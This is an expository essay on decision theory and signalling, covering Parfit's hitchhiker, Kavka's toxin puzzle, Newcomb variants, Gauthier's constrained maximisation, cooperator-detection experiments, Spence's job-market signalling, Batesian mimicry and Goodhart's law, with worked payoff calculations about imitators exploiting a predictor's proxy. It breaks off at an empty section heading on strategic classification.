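In the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case, a driver in the desert has to judge whether his passenger will pay him once they reach town, where he can't make her pay. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the ride costs $1,000, dying in the desert is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, and the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

Once in town, a follower of CDT won't pay, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. A follower of EDT won't pay either. She already knows she is safe, so paying would be evidence only that she was $1,000 poorer. If either of them can foresee this in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. A follower of FDT pays, because she thinks the driver's forecast depends on what her decision procedure chooses in town.

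Let h be the chance that the driver believes a person who will pay, and s the chance that he believes a person who won't. Compared with dying in the desert, the hitchhiker's prospects are:

- Being willing to pay: h × $999,000
- Only pretending to be willing: s × $1,000,000

If the driver is right 99% of the time about both kinds of people, being willing is worth $989,010 and pretending is worth $10,000. Willingness is better whenever the chance that he believes a liar (s) is less than 0.999 times the chance that he believes an honest passenger (h), so he needs hardly any skill at telling them apart. If he believes 90% of honest passengers and 89% of liars, willingness is worth $899,100 and pretending is worth $890,000.

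These figures compare two kinds of people before the driver decides, so a follower of CDT can accept them and still refuse to pay in town. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if it would be rational to bind yourself to pay, it must also be rational to act as though you had. They also point out that the problem has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem, where the more common view is that you should take both boxes. They suggest that people react differently to the two cases partly because a hitchhiker who doesn't pay betrays someone who saved her life. If so, the case supports FDT less than it seems to, since people may think she should pay out of gratitude, whatever their theory of choice.

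### Seeming willing without being willing

Whether a hitchhiker can fake willingness depends on what the driver uses to predict her behavior. If he believes anyone who says "I promise", those words are his predictive variable, and a liar can say them as easily as anyone else. But if he watches for a catch in the voice or a brief look of unease, she has to control signs that her real intentions normally produce. A trained actor might manage that, but someone who is dying of thirst and has one chance to persuade a stranger probably can't.

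If she can't fake willingness, she has to become willing in order to look willing. She could change her incentives, for example by giving the driver her passport until she has paid. She could also change what she cares about. Pragmatic FDT, which selects the best plan that a person can actually carry out, might recommend that she dwell on her gratitude until she really wants to pay.

If the hitchhiker cares more about keeping her word than about $1,000, CDT also tells her to pay, so she doesn't face much of a dilemma. A reader commenting on Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* similarly says that Newcomb-like problems may seem common only because we assume that people want nothing but money or pleasure, when they also care about integrity, their reputation and the other person.

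She seems to have an even better option, which is to sincerely intend to pay and then change her mind on arrival. The driver wants to know whether she will pay in town, but he can only examine her intention in the desert, which is a proxy for payment. His lie detector would find no lie, and she would get the ride for free. But she would have to change her mind without having planned to.

### The toxin puzzle

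*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner that you are sure is accurate will check your intention. If you pass, the money will be in your bank account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you may then change your mind. The billionaire is paying for the intention itself and doesn't care whether you drink, whereas the hitchhiker's driver uses intention as a proxy.

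If your plan at midnight is to collect the million and pour the toxin away, you don't intend to drink it, so you don't qualify for the money. You also can't decide tonight to intend to drink it and then change your mind tomorrow, since planning to change your mind is incompatible with having the intention. Kavka says that at most you would "intend to intend" to drink it.

The billionaire's contract forbids you to give yourself an extra incentive to drink, such as signing an agreement to donate everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't. It also rules out hypnosis and arranging to forget the relevant facts. You can't check whether earlier participants won only when they drank, because you are the first person to get the offer. Repeating "I will drink that toxin" as midnight approaches doesn't help either.

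Kavka's explanation is that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than a command you give yourself. The million dollars gives you a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. He compares intending with believing, since even for a large reward you couldn't simply decide to believe something you had no evidence for.

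He makes an exception for people who take such pride in keeping promises to themselves that they never release themselves from one. They could promise themselves to drink the toxin and mean it. The billionaire therefore rewards a trait that a person must have before the offer, and an ordinary person can't acquire it in an evening just because it would pay.

Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, replaces the perfect scanner with a fallible lie detector. You say whether you intend to drink, and the detector judges whether you are telling the truth. In his example, it catches 80% of lies and accepts 90% of true statements, and being ill is as bad as losing $100,000. Your four options have these expected values:

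| | You tell the truth about your intention | You lie about your intention |
|---|---|---|
| You intend to drink | $800,000 | $700,000 |
| You don't intend to drink | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The best option is to intend to drink and say so. Wapner argues, however, that a rational person who understands the situation can't form that intention, so only the bottom row is open to her. She should then lie and hope the detector makes a mistake. Wapner puts today's lie detectors at roughly 70–80% on both measures, though their accuracy is hard to determine. At those rates, a liar would win 20–30% of the time. He concludes that she probably won't get the money, which is true, but even a 20% chance of a million dollars makes the lie worthwhile.

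The $800,000 assumes that anyone who intends to drink the toxin does drink it. Under the contract, she could sincerely form the intention, reconsider in the morning and avoid the illness. That outcome would be worth $900,000. She can't plan this, but it might happen if she didn't think ahead. A hitchhiker who has never wondered how she will feel in town may likewise promise sincerely to pay, then notice on arrival that nothing obliges her to. A predictor that reads intentions can be wrong about people who aren't imitating anyone, because they don't know themselves well.

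### Committing yourself before the forecast

Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, sees an important similarity between the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem. In both, you can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. This fits his earlier advice to commit to one-boxing before the predictor gets its information, even though the evidence will later support taking both boxes. A predictor that reads dispositions would reward that commitment.

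Kavka's argument makes Burgess's advice hard to follow. Suppose a woman accepts all of the advice, including the claim that the evidence will later support taking both boxes. She then expects to take both, so she can't sincerely intend to take one, and a good predictor will notice. To get the million, she needs a commitment that will hold even after she comes to think that taking both boxes is better.

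Yudkowsky and Soares report that Burgess accepts this kind of inconsistency over time as rational. They disagree because they think a theory that advises its followers to stop using it as soon as possible is not a strong candidate for the correct theory of choice. Giving such advice is an awkward feature of CDT, but it doesn't prove CDT wrong. A person with sound judgement can have good reason to take a drug that will impair it, if someone pays her enough.

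Schwarz agrees that anyone who knows about the problem before the forecast and can commit herself to one-boxing should do so. But he describes this as *binding*, which effectively turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. When the boxes are in front of her, she will take one without deciding to. On his view, a rational person might therefore end up one-boxing even though nobody can rationally decide to one-box.

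Schwarz became interested in this after teaching Newcomb's problem to undergraduates. Few of the one-boxers turned out to follow EDT. After some discussion, many agreed that they would leave the $1,000 behind even if both boxes were transparent, a case in which EDT recommends taking it. They one-boxed because committing to one-boxing would make the million likely to be there. Schwarz finds this reasoning most convincing when people know about the problem in advance. In the standard version they don't, so they would need to have committed already, in case they ever met such a predictor.

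Should everyone do that? Schwarz doubts it, because of a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as before, but the opaque one contains a million only if a demon has worked out that you would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since the demon's forecast concerns a different choice. If the forecasts are accurate, people leave with these amounts:

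| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Disposed to one-box in Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Disposed to two-box in Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Someone who is equally likely to face Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge does $500 better on average if she is a two-boxer. But a one-boxer does better if Newcomb's problem is even 0.2% more likely, so which disposition is better depends almost entirely on which predictor is more common. Schwarz thinks we can't tell without knowing more about the world.

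One of his readers objects that we do know more. People constantly decide whether to trust others by assessing their character, while demons who punish trustworthy people are rare. This seems broadly right, with exceptions such as a gang leader looking for someone who will betray a friend. But it mostly supports being trustworthy. A woman can be disposed to pay drivers who rescue her, because she promised to, and still take both boxes from a predictor to whom she has promised nothing.

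Schwarz also says that Newcomb's Revenge is no more unfair than the original problem. It is more unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because what the agent wins depends on what she would do in a different problem. This difference matters if we are judging her choice in front of the boxes, but much less if we are asking what sort of person she should want to be, since both demons reward a disposition she already has when she arrives.

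### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier gave the best-known argument that having a trustworthy disposition benefits the person who has it. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, they get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each person does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that they both cooperate than that they both defect.

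*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) explains that Gauthier starts from Hobbes's answer in *Leviathan* to the Foole, a character who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that people who need allies will accept such a man only by mistake. Gauthier develops this reply by comparing two kinds of people. *Straightforward maximisers* always do what is best for them at the time, so they defect. *Constrained maximisers* cooperate with those they expect to cooperate in return, even when they could get away with defecting, and defect against everyone else.

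People's dispositions are not completely transparent to others. If they were, constrained maximisers would cooperate with one another and straightforward maximisers could never exploit anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that we can often predict what others will do, which suggests that we are at least "translucent". It adds that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals because they sometimes have to deliberate in public.

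Whether constraint pays among translucent people depends on how often they recognise one another. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she wrongly trusts him and gets nothing with probability q, and otherwise both defect. Their average winnings are then:

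- Constrained maximisers: 1 + r × p − (1 − r) × q
- Straightforward maximisers: 1 + 2 × r × q

In both formulas, the first dollar is what people get when everyone defects. Constrained maximisers gain $1 each time they cooperate with one another and lose $1 each time someone exploits them. A straightforward maximiser gains an extra $2 whenever he finds a victim. Constraint pays when

p / q > 1 + 1/r

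If half the population is constrained, successful recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. That ratio must be above about 2.1 if 90% are constrained, and above 11 if only 10% are.

But someone who followed Gauthier's advice for purely selfish reasons would surely prefer to look constrained and cheat. Suppose that half the population is constrained and p is 60%. When q is 10%, constrained maximisers average $1.25 and straightforward maximisers $1.10. If the straightforward maximisers then practise looking sincere until q is 30%, constrained maximisers average only $1.15 and straightforward maximisers $1.30. Gauthier responds that constrained maximisers have a strong interest in learning to detect cheats. That is true, but cheats have just as strong an interest in learning to avoid detection, and the argument doesn't guarantee that they will be worse at it.

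Gauthier's argument is strongest for an individual who is a poor actor. The chance q in the formula is an average, but her decision depends on how often she herself could pass as constrained. A woman who blushes whenever she lies should become constrained even in a population where most people could profitably cheat.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, finds that the argument can apply only to a single person entering a population of people who follow simple rules and don't choose their dispositions rationally. When two rational people choose dispositions against each other, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. One possible reason is that r depends on what everyone else chooses, whereas the formula treats it as fixed. If nobody else is constrained, there is no one to recognise, so being the first offers no advantage.

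The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same question that arose for the hitchhiker in town. Even if two people can see that they both intend to cooperate, why should either expect the other to follow through when they would gain by not doing so? According to the entry, the idea that agents will follow through is more convincing for computer programs, which can't reconsider once they are running. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs that could read and run each other before choosing. His version of constrained maximisation cooperated with copies of itself and defected against programs that always defected.

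Another of Danielson's programs did better by cooperating only when this was necessary to make the other program cooperate. It therefore cooperated with copies of itself but defected against programs that would cooperate regardless. With the payoffs above, it earned $3 from each unconditional cooperator, while the constrained maximiser earned $2. So even if nobody can disguise a disposition, the most profitable disposition may not be the one Gauthier recommends.

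### Can people tell who will cooperate?

*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) describes a 1993 experiment in which Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether strangers can recognise cooperators. Ninety-nine participants talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as above. Each then predicted what the other two would do. Anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem cooperative, but the 198 predictions were still right more often than chance.

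Sparks and colleagues ran three similar studies. They found no sign of above-chance prediction in the first, which had 60 participants. But when they combined their three studies with the original and two earlier replications, 1,368 predictions in all, people did predict one another's choices better than chance. Since a study of 60 people can fail to detect this ability, people are unlikely to be nearly as accurate as the hitchhiker's driver, who is right 99% of the time.

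Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) got a more negative result with a different design in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*. They asked 105 students to talk in groups of three for ten minutes, without telling them that a game would follow. Each student then received $3 for each partner, which she could keep or pass on, and the experimenters doubled whatever she passed on. The students cooperated in 136 of 206 decisions (66%).

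That figure shows why accuracy must be compared with chance. An observer who learned nothing from the conversation would have been right 66% of the time by always guessing "cooperate", and about 55% of the time by guessing it at random in 66% of cases. Manson and colleagues therefore judged accuracy against both how often people cooperated and how often the observers predicted it.

By this standard, the students couldn't predict how their partners would treat them, or how their two partners would treat each other. People who watched a video of the conversation, knowing that they would have to guess, did no better. Only viewers who had not been told about the game beforehand came close to beating chance, and they were significantly accurate only about people of the opposite sex. The observers agreed with one another no more than expected by chance.

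The announcement may explain much of the difference. When people know that a game is coming, they can promise to cooperate, and their listeners can try to judge whether the promise is sincere. Manson and colleagues point out that this is closer to detecting liars than to detecting defectors. In their experiment, nobody had yet formed an intention about the game, so observers could look only for a general disposition. The students may not have had much of a general disposition, since their choices depended partly on their partners. For example, they cooperated more with attractive partners.

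But the announcement can't be the whole explanation. DeSteno and colleagues also gave people an unannounced game, and those who had talked face to face predicted each other's choices more accurately than those who had chatted online. DeSteno's team found that people who more often crossed their arms, leaned back, or touched their hands or face shared less money. Manson and colleagues counted the same four gestures and found that the counts predicted neither who would defect nor whom observers would expect to defect.

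DeSteno's team also programmed a humanoid robot to make these gestures, and people expected it to share less than when it made other gestures. The robot had no feelings, so people's expectations depended on the gestures themselves, as a forecast can depend on an accent. A person who learned to keep her hands still might therefore seem more generous than she was.

Facial expressions may be equally open to imitation. In one of the replications that Sparks and colleagues included, people who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to cooperate than people who showed contempt. This was true whether or not they smiled with their eyes, which many psychologists consider difficult to fake. If an ordinary smile is just as informative, a cheat may not need much acting ability. Other researchers have linked cooperation to stable features, finding that men with more masculine faces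 tend to cooperate less. A man can't easily change the shape of his jaw, but its shape doesn't depend on his decisions either, so for him this predictor is much like one that reads nationality.

Above-chance prediction is also not enough for Gauthier's argument. Suppose that observers correctly trust 90% of constrained maximisers but also trust 60% of straightforward ones. If the population is evenly split, they are right 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. But two constrained maximisers recognise each other only 81% of the time if their judgements are independent, and the ratio of this rate to the 60% rate of misplaced trust is 1.35. Even if nearly everyone is constrained, constraint does better than straightforward maximisation only when this ratio is above 2. If observers trusted only 20% of straightforward maximisers, the ratio would be about 4, and constraint would do better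 once about a third of the population was constrained.

Even a predictor that simulates the whole person relies on a stand-in for her choice. A clock might run in the real room but not in the simulated one, and she might take one box whenever it is stopped and both whenever it is running. The predictor would then see her take one box in the simulation and fill the opaque box, but in the real room she would see the clock running and take both.

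## What happens when many people imitate

When the first English two-boxer passes as a Scot, a Scottish accent remains almost as good a sign of one-boxing as before. But anyone else who can fake the accent has the same reason to do it. If enough people do, the accent stops being evidence of one-boxing, even while the predictor keeps using it.

### Counting the imitators

Take the 1,000 Scots and 1,000 English people again, with a predictor that fills the opaque box for anyone who sounds Scottish. Let f be the share of the English who pass as Scots, and suppose that all of them are two-boxers. The number of people who sound Scottish is then 1,000 × (1 + f), and 900 of them one-box, as before. The number who sound English is 1,000 × (1 − f), and 100 of them one-box. The one-boxing rates are therefore:

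- People who sound Scottish: 0.9 / (1 + f)
- People who sound English: 0.1 / (1 − f)

| Share of the English who pass as Scots (f) | One-boxing rate, sounds Scottish | One-boxing rate, sounds English | Forecasts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 12.5% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 20% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 100% | 45% |

The rate among people who sound English rises because two-boxers keep leaving that group, while its 100 one-boxers stay.

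When f is 0.8, a person who sounds Scottish is exactly as likely to one-box as a person who sounds English, so the accent is no longer an informative feature. It is still the predictive variable, since an English person who switched accents would find a full box instead of an empty one. If the last 100 English two-boxers learn the accent too, everyone who still sounds English one-boxes, so a Scottish accent becomes evidence of two-boxing. The predictor's rule is then less accurate than a coin toss.

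Imitation also undermines the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?". One-boxers average $900,000 however many people fake the accent, because 900 of them are Scots with full boxes and 100 are English people with empty ones. Two-boxers average $101,000 plus f × $1,000,000, which comes to $901,000 when f is 0.8. An EDT follower who didn't know how she sounded to the predictor would take one box if f was below 0.799 and both if it was above.

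The predictor's rule stays the same, so the 800th person to fake the accent gains as much as the first. The incentive to imitate therefore doesn't weaken as more people do it.

### When the Scots change instead

An accent can also stop being informative without anyone faking it. Suppose Scots who used to one-box realise their boxes are full anyway and start taking both. If a share t of all Scots switch, the one-boxing rate among people who sound Scottish falls to 0.9 − t, while the rate among people who sound English stays at 10%. The two rates are equal when t is 0.8, the same figure as before, but both are now 10%.

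The predictor's accuracy falls equally fast in the two cases, so it couldn't tell from its number of mistakes which one was happening. It would have to look at where the mistakes were, or count how many people sound Scottish. Here is each case when it has gone a little over halfway:

| | 500 English two-boxers fake the accent | 500 Scots switch to two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| People who sound Scottish | 1,500 | 1,000 |
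| One-boxing rate among them | 60% | 40% |
| One-boxing rate among people who sound English | 20% | 10% |
| Right forecasts, going by accent | 65% | 65% |
| Right forecasts, going by accurate birth records | 90% | 65% |

Imitators break the link between accent and nationality. Nationality still predicts the choice as well as before, so a predictor with accurate birth records would be unaffected. But if the Scots themselves change their behaviour, nationality no longer predicts the choice, and a better method of identifying Scots won't help.

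News of the rule gives the English a reason to fake the accent and the Scots a reason to take both boxes, so both could easily happen together. If 400 people in each nation act on the news, the predictor is right only half the time. The accent still carries some information, since 36% of people who sound Scottish one-box, compared with 17% of the rest. But a forecaster could do better by predicting two-boxing for everyone, which would be right 70% of the time.

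### What keeps imitators out

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when a feature that people can change will remain informative. He calls features that people can change *signals* and those they can't, such as nationality, *indices*. An accent is a signal, since a person can alter it with some effort.

In his model, an employer can't see how productive applicants are, but can see how much education they have. Some applicants produce 1 unit and others produce 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but it comes more easily to the productive group. An amount y of it costs them y/2, in money and effort, and costs the others y. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. The employer's beliefs about education turn out to be right under two conditions:

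- The less productive applicants do without it: 1 > 2 − y*, so y* must be more than 1.
- The more productive applicants get it: 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* must be less than 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly. A requirement works only if imitating the productive group costs more than the imitator gains. If the employer asked for only 0.8, the less productive applicants would spend 0.8 to raise their wage by 1, so everyone would qualify and the employer could not use education to tell the groups apart.

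Scots will certainly have a Scottish accent, since it costs them nothing. The accent keeps the English out only if faking it costs more than the prize multiplied by the chance of passing. If coaching costs $1,000 and gives a 40% chance of passing, faking the accent isn't worthwhile for a prize below $2,500. An imitator who tried for $2,000 would expect to lose $200, while one who tried for $1,000,000 would expect to gain $399,000. A predictor's good record at low stakes is therefore a poor guide to its performance at high stakes, even if the accent is no easier to fake.

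Some people find an accent harder to fake than others, so the number of imitators grows gradually as the prize rises. Suppose the cost of a convincing accent is spread evenly from nothing to $10,000 among the 900 English two-boxers. With a prize of $1,000, 90 of them fake the accent, and people who sound Scottish still one-box 83% of the time. With a prize of $5,000, 450 fake it, and the rate falls to 62%. At $9,000, 810 fake it, and people who sound Scottish are slightly less likely to one-box than people who don't.

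Spence gives home ownership as an example of a feature that remains informative. People could buy houses to impress lenders, but they don't, because a house costs far more than they would gain from easier credit. Home ownership therefore works like an index in the loan market, although people can change it. It would presumably stop working this way if lenders offered homeowners enough.

However, expensive imitation protects a predictor only from imitators. Spence requires the cost of a signal to vary with productivity, which is what the employer wants to forecast. The cost of a Scottish accent varies with nationality, which is only a proxy for the choice. A Scot who plans to take both boxes already has the accent, so making coaching more expensive would not prevent the second kind of failure. Gintis et al. (2001) find a condition like Spence's in an evolutionary model where people show their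 quality by doing something useful for their group. Honest signalling can be stable in this model if it costs low-quality people sufficiently more than high-quality people, and if high-quality people are neither too common nor too rare.

Even a signal that works may leave everyone worse off. If the two groups of applicants are the same size and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive get 1, and the more productive get 2 but spend more than 0.5 on education. Both groups would therefore prefer an employer who ignored education.

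Spence also shows that a useless requirement can persist. Suppose an employer pays 1.5 to people who have a qualification and 1 to people who don't. If the qualification costs everyone less than 0.5, they will all get it, and the employer will learn nothing about them from it. Anyone who refused to get it would still be worse off. The same would be true of a Scottish accent if the English one-boxers also learned it. Everyone would sound Scottish, half of them would one-box, and the accent's only use would be to avoid the empty box given to people who sound English.

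### A stable mix of honest people and impostors

When it is easy to look trustworthy, people can still limit the damage from impostors by checking. The economist Robert Frank, who helped run the 1993 experiment on whether strangers can recognise cooperators, built a model of this. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he asks whether a selfish person who could choose her own tastes would choose to have a conscience. A blush that reveals a lie is embarrassing at the time, but others may trust her when it matters if they know she blushes when she lies.

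*The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short summary of Frank's argument, explains why honest people don't take over completely. If every cheat were born with a D for "defector" on the forehead, cheats could deal only with one another and would die out. In reality, investigating everyone they do business with would cost honest people too much, so some cheats survive. Cheats become more common as the cost of checking people's characters rises.

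Some invented payoffs show how such a mix can settle. Use the prisoner's dilemma from Gauthier's argument, in which two cooperators get $2 each, two defectors get $1 each, and a lone defector gets $3 while the cooperator gets nothing. Honest people cooperate, while impostors look honest and defect. An honest person can pay 20 cents to find out which kind of person she has met, and if he is an impostor she defects too. Let h be the share of honest people in the population. Her average winnings are:

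- If she trusts everyone: 2h
- If she checks everyone: 2h + (1 − h) − 0.20, which simplifies to 0.80 + h

These are equal when h is 80%.

| Impostors in the population | An honest person who trusts gets | An honest person who checks gets | What honest people do | Impostors get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.80 | $1.70 | All trust | $2.80 |
| 20% | $1.60 | $1.60 | 62.5% check | $1.60 |
| 40% | $1.20 | $1.40 | All check | $1.00 |

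Suppose whichever kind of person does better becomes more common, perhaps because others copy success. When impostors are rare, checking wastes money, so honest people stop doing it and the impostors multiply. When impostors are common, everyone checks and the impostors do badly. The population therefore moves towards 20% impostors, where both kinds average $1.60.

If a check costs 40 cents, the mix settles at 40% impostors. Above 50 cents, no mix is stable and the impostors take over. Honest people also need to be common enough at the start. With 20-cent checks, if fewer than a fifth of people are honest, even those who check everyone get less than the $1 that impostors get.

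Honest people would lose more by checking for the last few impostors than by occasionally being cheated, so nobody has a reason to get rid of them. A predictor that never checks accents is like a population that trusts everyone, so the English two-boxers can all fake the accent without triggering the checks that limit impostors among people.

### Harmless animals that look dangerous

Some harmless animals have evolved to look like poisonous or stinging ones, which predators have learned to avoid. Biologists call this *Batesian mimicry* and the dangerous animal the *model*. According to *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, mimicry works less well as mimics become more common relative to their models. A species can therefore settle into a mix of mimics and non-mimics if the two forms come to do equally well before every member is a mimic.

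A bird's choice shows why the gain from imitation falls. Suppose a harmless insect is worth 1 unit of food to the bird and a sting is as bad as losing 4 units. The bird should leave striped insects alone as long as fewer than 80% are harmless. Above 80%, striped insects are worth eating on average, so the stripes no longer protect the insects that have them.

Field studies fit this account. Tsurui-Sato, Sato and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence for frequency-dependent selection maintaining polymorphism in the Batesian mimic Papilio polytes*, studied a butterfly in Japan's Ryukyu Islands in which only some females mimic. They report evidence that the number of models limits the number of mimics. *Does spatial variation in predation pressure modulate selection for aposematism?* reports 1,405 models and 61 mimics, or about 23 models per mimic, across three groups of butterflies that share warning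 patterns. These counts alone don't prove that the number of models limits the number of mimics, since mimics could be rare for other reasons.

How good a copy has to be also depends on how dangerous the model is. *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* reports that, in most studies, predators attack poor mimics more often than good ones, but less often than non-mimics. One proposed explanation is that mimics face less pressure to improve when attacking the model is very harmful to the predator. With the bird's payoffs, an insect that looks only 30% likely to sting is safe if a sting lowers the bird's payoff by 4, but gets eaten if a sting lowers it by 1. Similarly, a predictor that loses a lot by leaving a real Scot's box empty might accept a rather poor Scottish accent.

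Mimics may harm their models less than the simple account implies. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* describes a simulation in which predators with plenty of other prey don't need to find out whether the warning colours are genuine, so mimics weaken the warning much less.

The butterflies differ from the English imitators in one important way. A mimic's protection depends on how many others are doing the same thing, because predators learn from the insects they eat. The accent is worth $1,000,000 to an imitator however many others have it, because the predictor's rule is fixed. The two cases become more alike if we bring back Hoang's predictor, which fills the box with a probability equal to the person's chance of one-boxing, and let it keep its figures up to date. A Scottish accent is then worth the difference between the two one-boxing rates, multiplied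 by the prize:

(0.9 / (1 + f) − 0.1 / (1 − f)) × $1,000,000

The first imitator gains about $800,000. The gain falls to $400,000 when half the English have the accent, and to nothing when the fraction who have it, f, reaches 0.8. If faking the accent cost everyone $400,000, imitation would stop at half. If coaching cost $1,000, imitation would continue until f was just below 0.8, and the accent would then be almost worthless as evidence.

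### The secret handshake

Another result from evolutionary theory describes how a signal can spread before anyone copies it. Robson's *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1989) studies populations stuck with a poor way of behaving that no individual can profitably abandon alone. It then introduces a mutant with a signal that doesn't reduce its fitness. Mutants behave like everyone else when they meet someone without the signal, but when two mutants meet, they recognise each other and switch to a better behaviour. They do at least as well as the others in every encounter and better in some, so they spread. Robson calls the signal a "secret handshake".

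In a population where everyone keeps left, two drivers who meet on a narrow road get $1 each. They would get $2 each if both kept right, and nothing if they chose differently. If a share m of drivers use a handshake to recognize each other, and keep right only with each other, they average $1 + m, compared with $1 for everyone else. Someone who faked the handshake and then kept left would cause a collision and gain nothing, so an impostor would want to keep right, as the other driver expects.

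The prisoner's dilemma is different. Begin with a population of defectors, who get $1 each, and introduce people who cooperate only with those who give the handshake. They spread at first for the same reason. But now someone who gives the handshake and defects gets $3 from each of them. If a share m of the population are genuine and a share n are impostors, the averages are:

- Genuine: 1 + m − n
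- Impostors: 1 + 2m
- People who don't give the handshake: 1

Impostors always do better than genuine cooperators, and once impostors outnumber them, genuine cooperators do worse than people who ignore the handshake. The cooperators die out, everyone gets $1 again, and the handshake no longer predicts cooperation.

Biologists call a version of this problem the *green-beard effect*, after a thought experiment by William Hamilton. A gene that gave its carriers a green beard, and made them help others with green beards, could spread. But an animal could then do well by growing the beard and helping no one. In some models cooperation survives because beards come in many colours. When cheats have copied one colour, helpers with a rarer colour begin to do better.

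Faking a Scottish accent is closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the narrow road, because an imitator gains an extra $1,000 by not doing what Scots usually do. But the Scots don't disappear as the cooperators did, because the imitator's million comes from the predictor and each Scot still finds a full box. Scots have their accent for reasons unrelated to the imitators, just as wasps didn't get their stripes from the hoverflies that copy them.

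### Goodhart's law

These cases resemble a problem the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975 when discussing monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here "target" means something people aim for, such as sounding Scottish, not the choice the predictor forecasts.

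Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the link between a goal and its proxy can fail:

- **Regressional:** choosing cases by an imperfect proxy also selects for whatever makes it differ from the goal.
- **Extremal:** at extreme values of the proxy, its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the person using the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks the link.
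- **Adversarial:** someone else, with different aims, breaks it.

Faking the accent is adversarial, since the imitator wants the million and doesn't care whether the forecast is right. It fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call a "normal cobra effect", named after a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In this kind of case, the regulator gives people a reason to score well on the proxy, and they find a way to raise their scores without serving the regulator's purpose. Here, people who want the million hire a voice coach, which changes their accent but not which boxes they take.

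The analogy with the cobra story is slightly imperfect. The authorities wanted people to kill cobras, whereas the predictor offers the million based on a forecast and isn't trying to influence anyone. But an English person who knows the rule has the same incentive to fake a Scottish accent whether or not the predictor meant to create one.

The other failure, in which Scots start taking both boxes, is harder to classify. If they do so because they have understood the rule, people with different aims from the predictor's have again made its proxy useless, though nobody has changed their accent. If they do so because of a change in Scottish schooling, Goodhart's law doesn't apply, since Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for cases where optimisation causes the proxy to fail. The office workers whose lunchtime visits made suits useless as a clue for the watch-shop assistant weren't optimising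 anything either.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post about Garrabrant's original list, objects that "adversarial" may be too broad to be a useful category. The accent case partly supports this objection. The label covers both the English who fake an accent and the Scots who exploit the rule, but accurate birth records would stop only the English.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far becomes useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely when very large gaps are fairly common.

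Their result doesn't carry over directly to an accent that the predictor hears simply as Scottish or English, but both outcomes appear in the population calculation. At f = 0.8 the accent is useless, and above that it misleads. Which outcome we get depends on who the imitators are. If they were a random tenth, half or nine-tenths of the English, one in ten of them would be a one-boxer, and the rate among people who sound Scottish would be

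(0.9 + 0.1f) / (1 + f)

When 80% of English people imitate the accent (f = 0.8), 54% of the people who sound Scottish one-box, compared with only 10% of those who sound English. The rate among people who sound Scottish never falls below 50%, so sounding Scottish never becomes evidence against one-boxing. The accent becomes useless to the predictor only when every English person has learned it, because then everyone sounds Scottish.

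## How a predictor can guard against imitation

The predictor in Newcomb's problem loses nothing when its forecast is wrong, so it can keep filling boxes for people who sound Scottish long after the accent has stopped predicting their choices. A lender or a school loses money or good students when it forecasts badly, so it has a reason to choose its rule with imitators in mind. Computer scientists call the study of such rules *strategic classification*.

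### Choosing a rule that people will respond to

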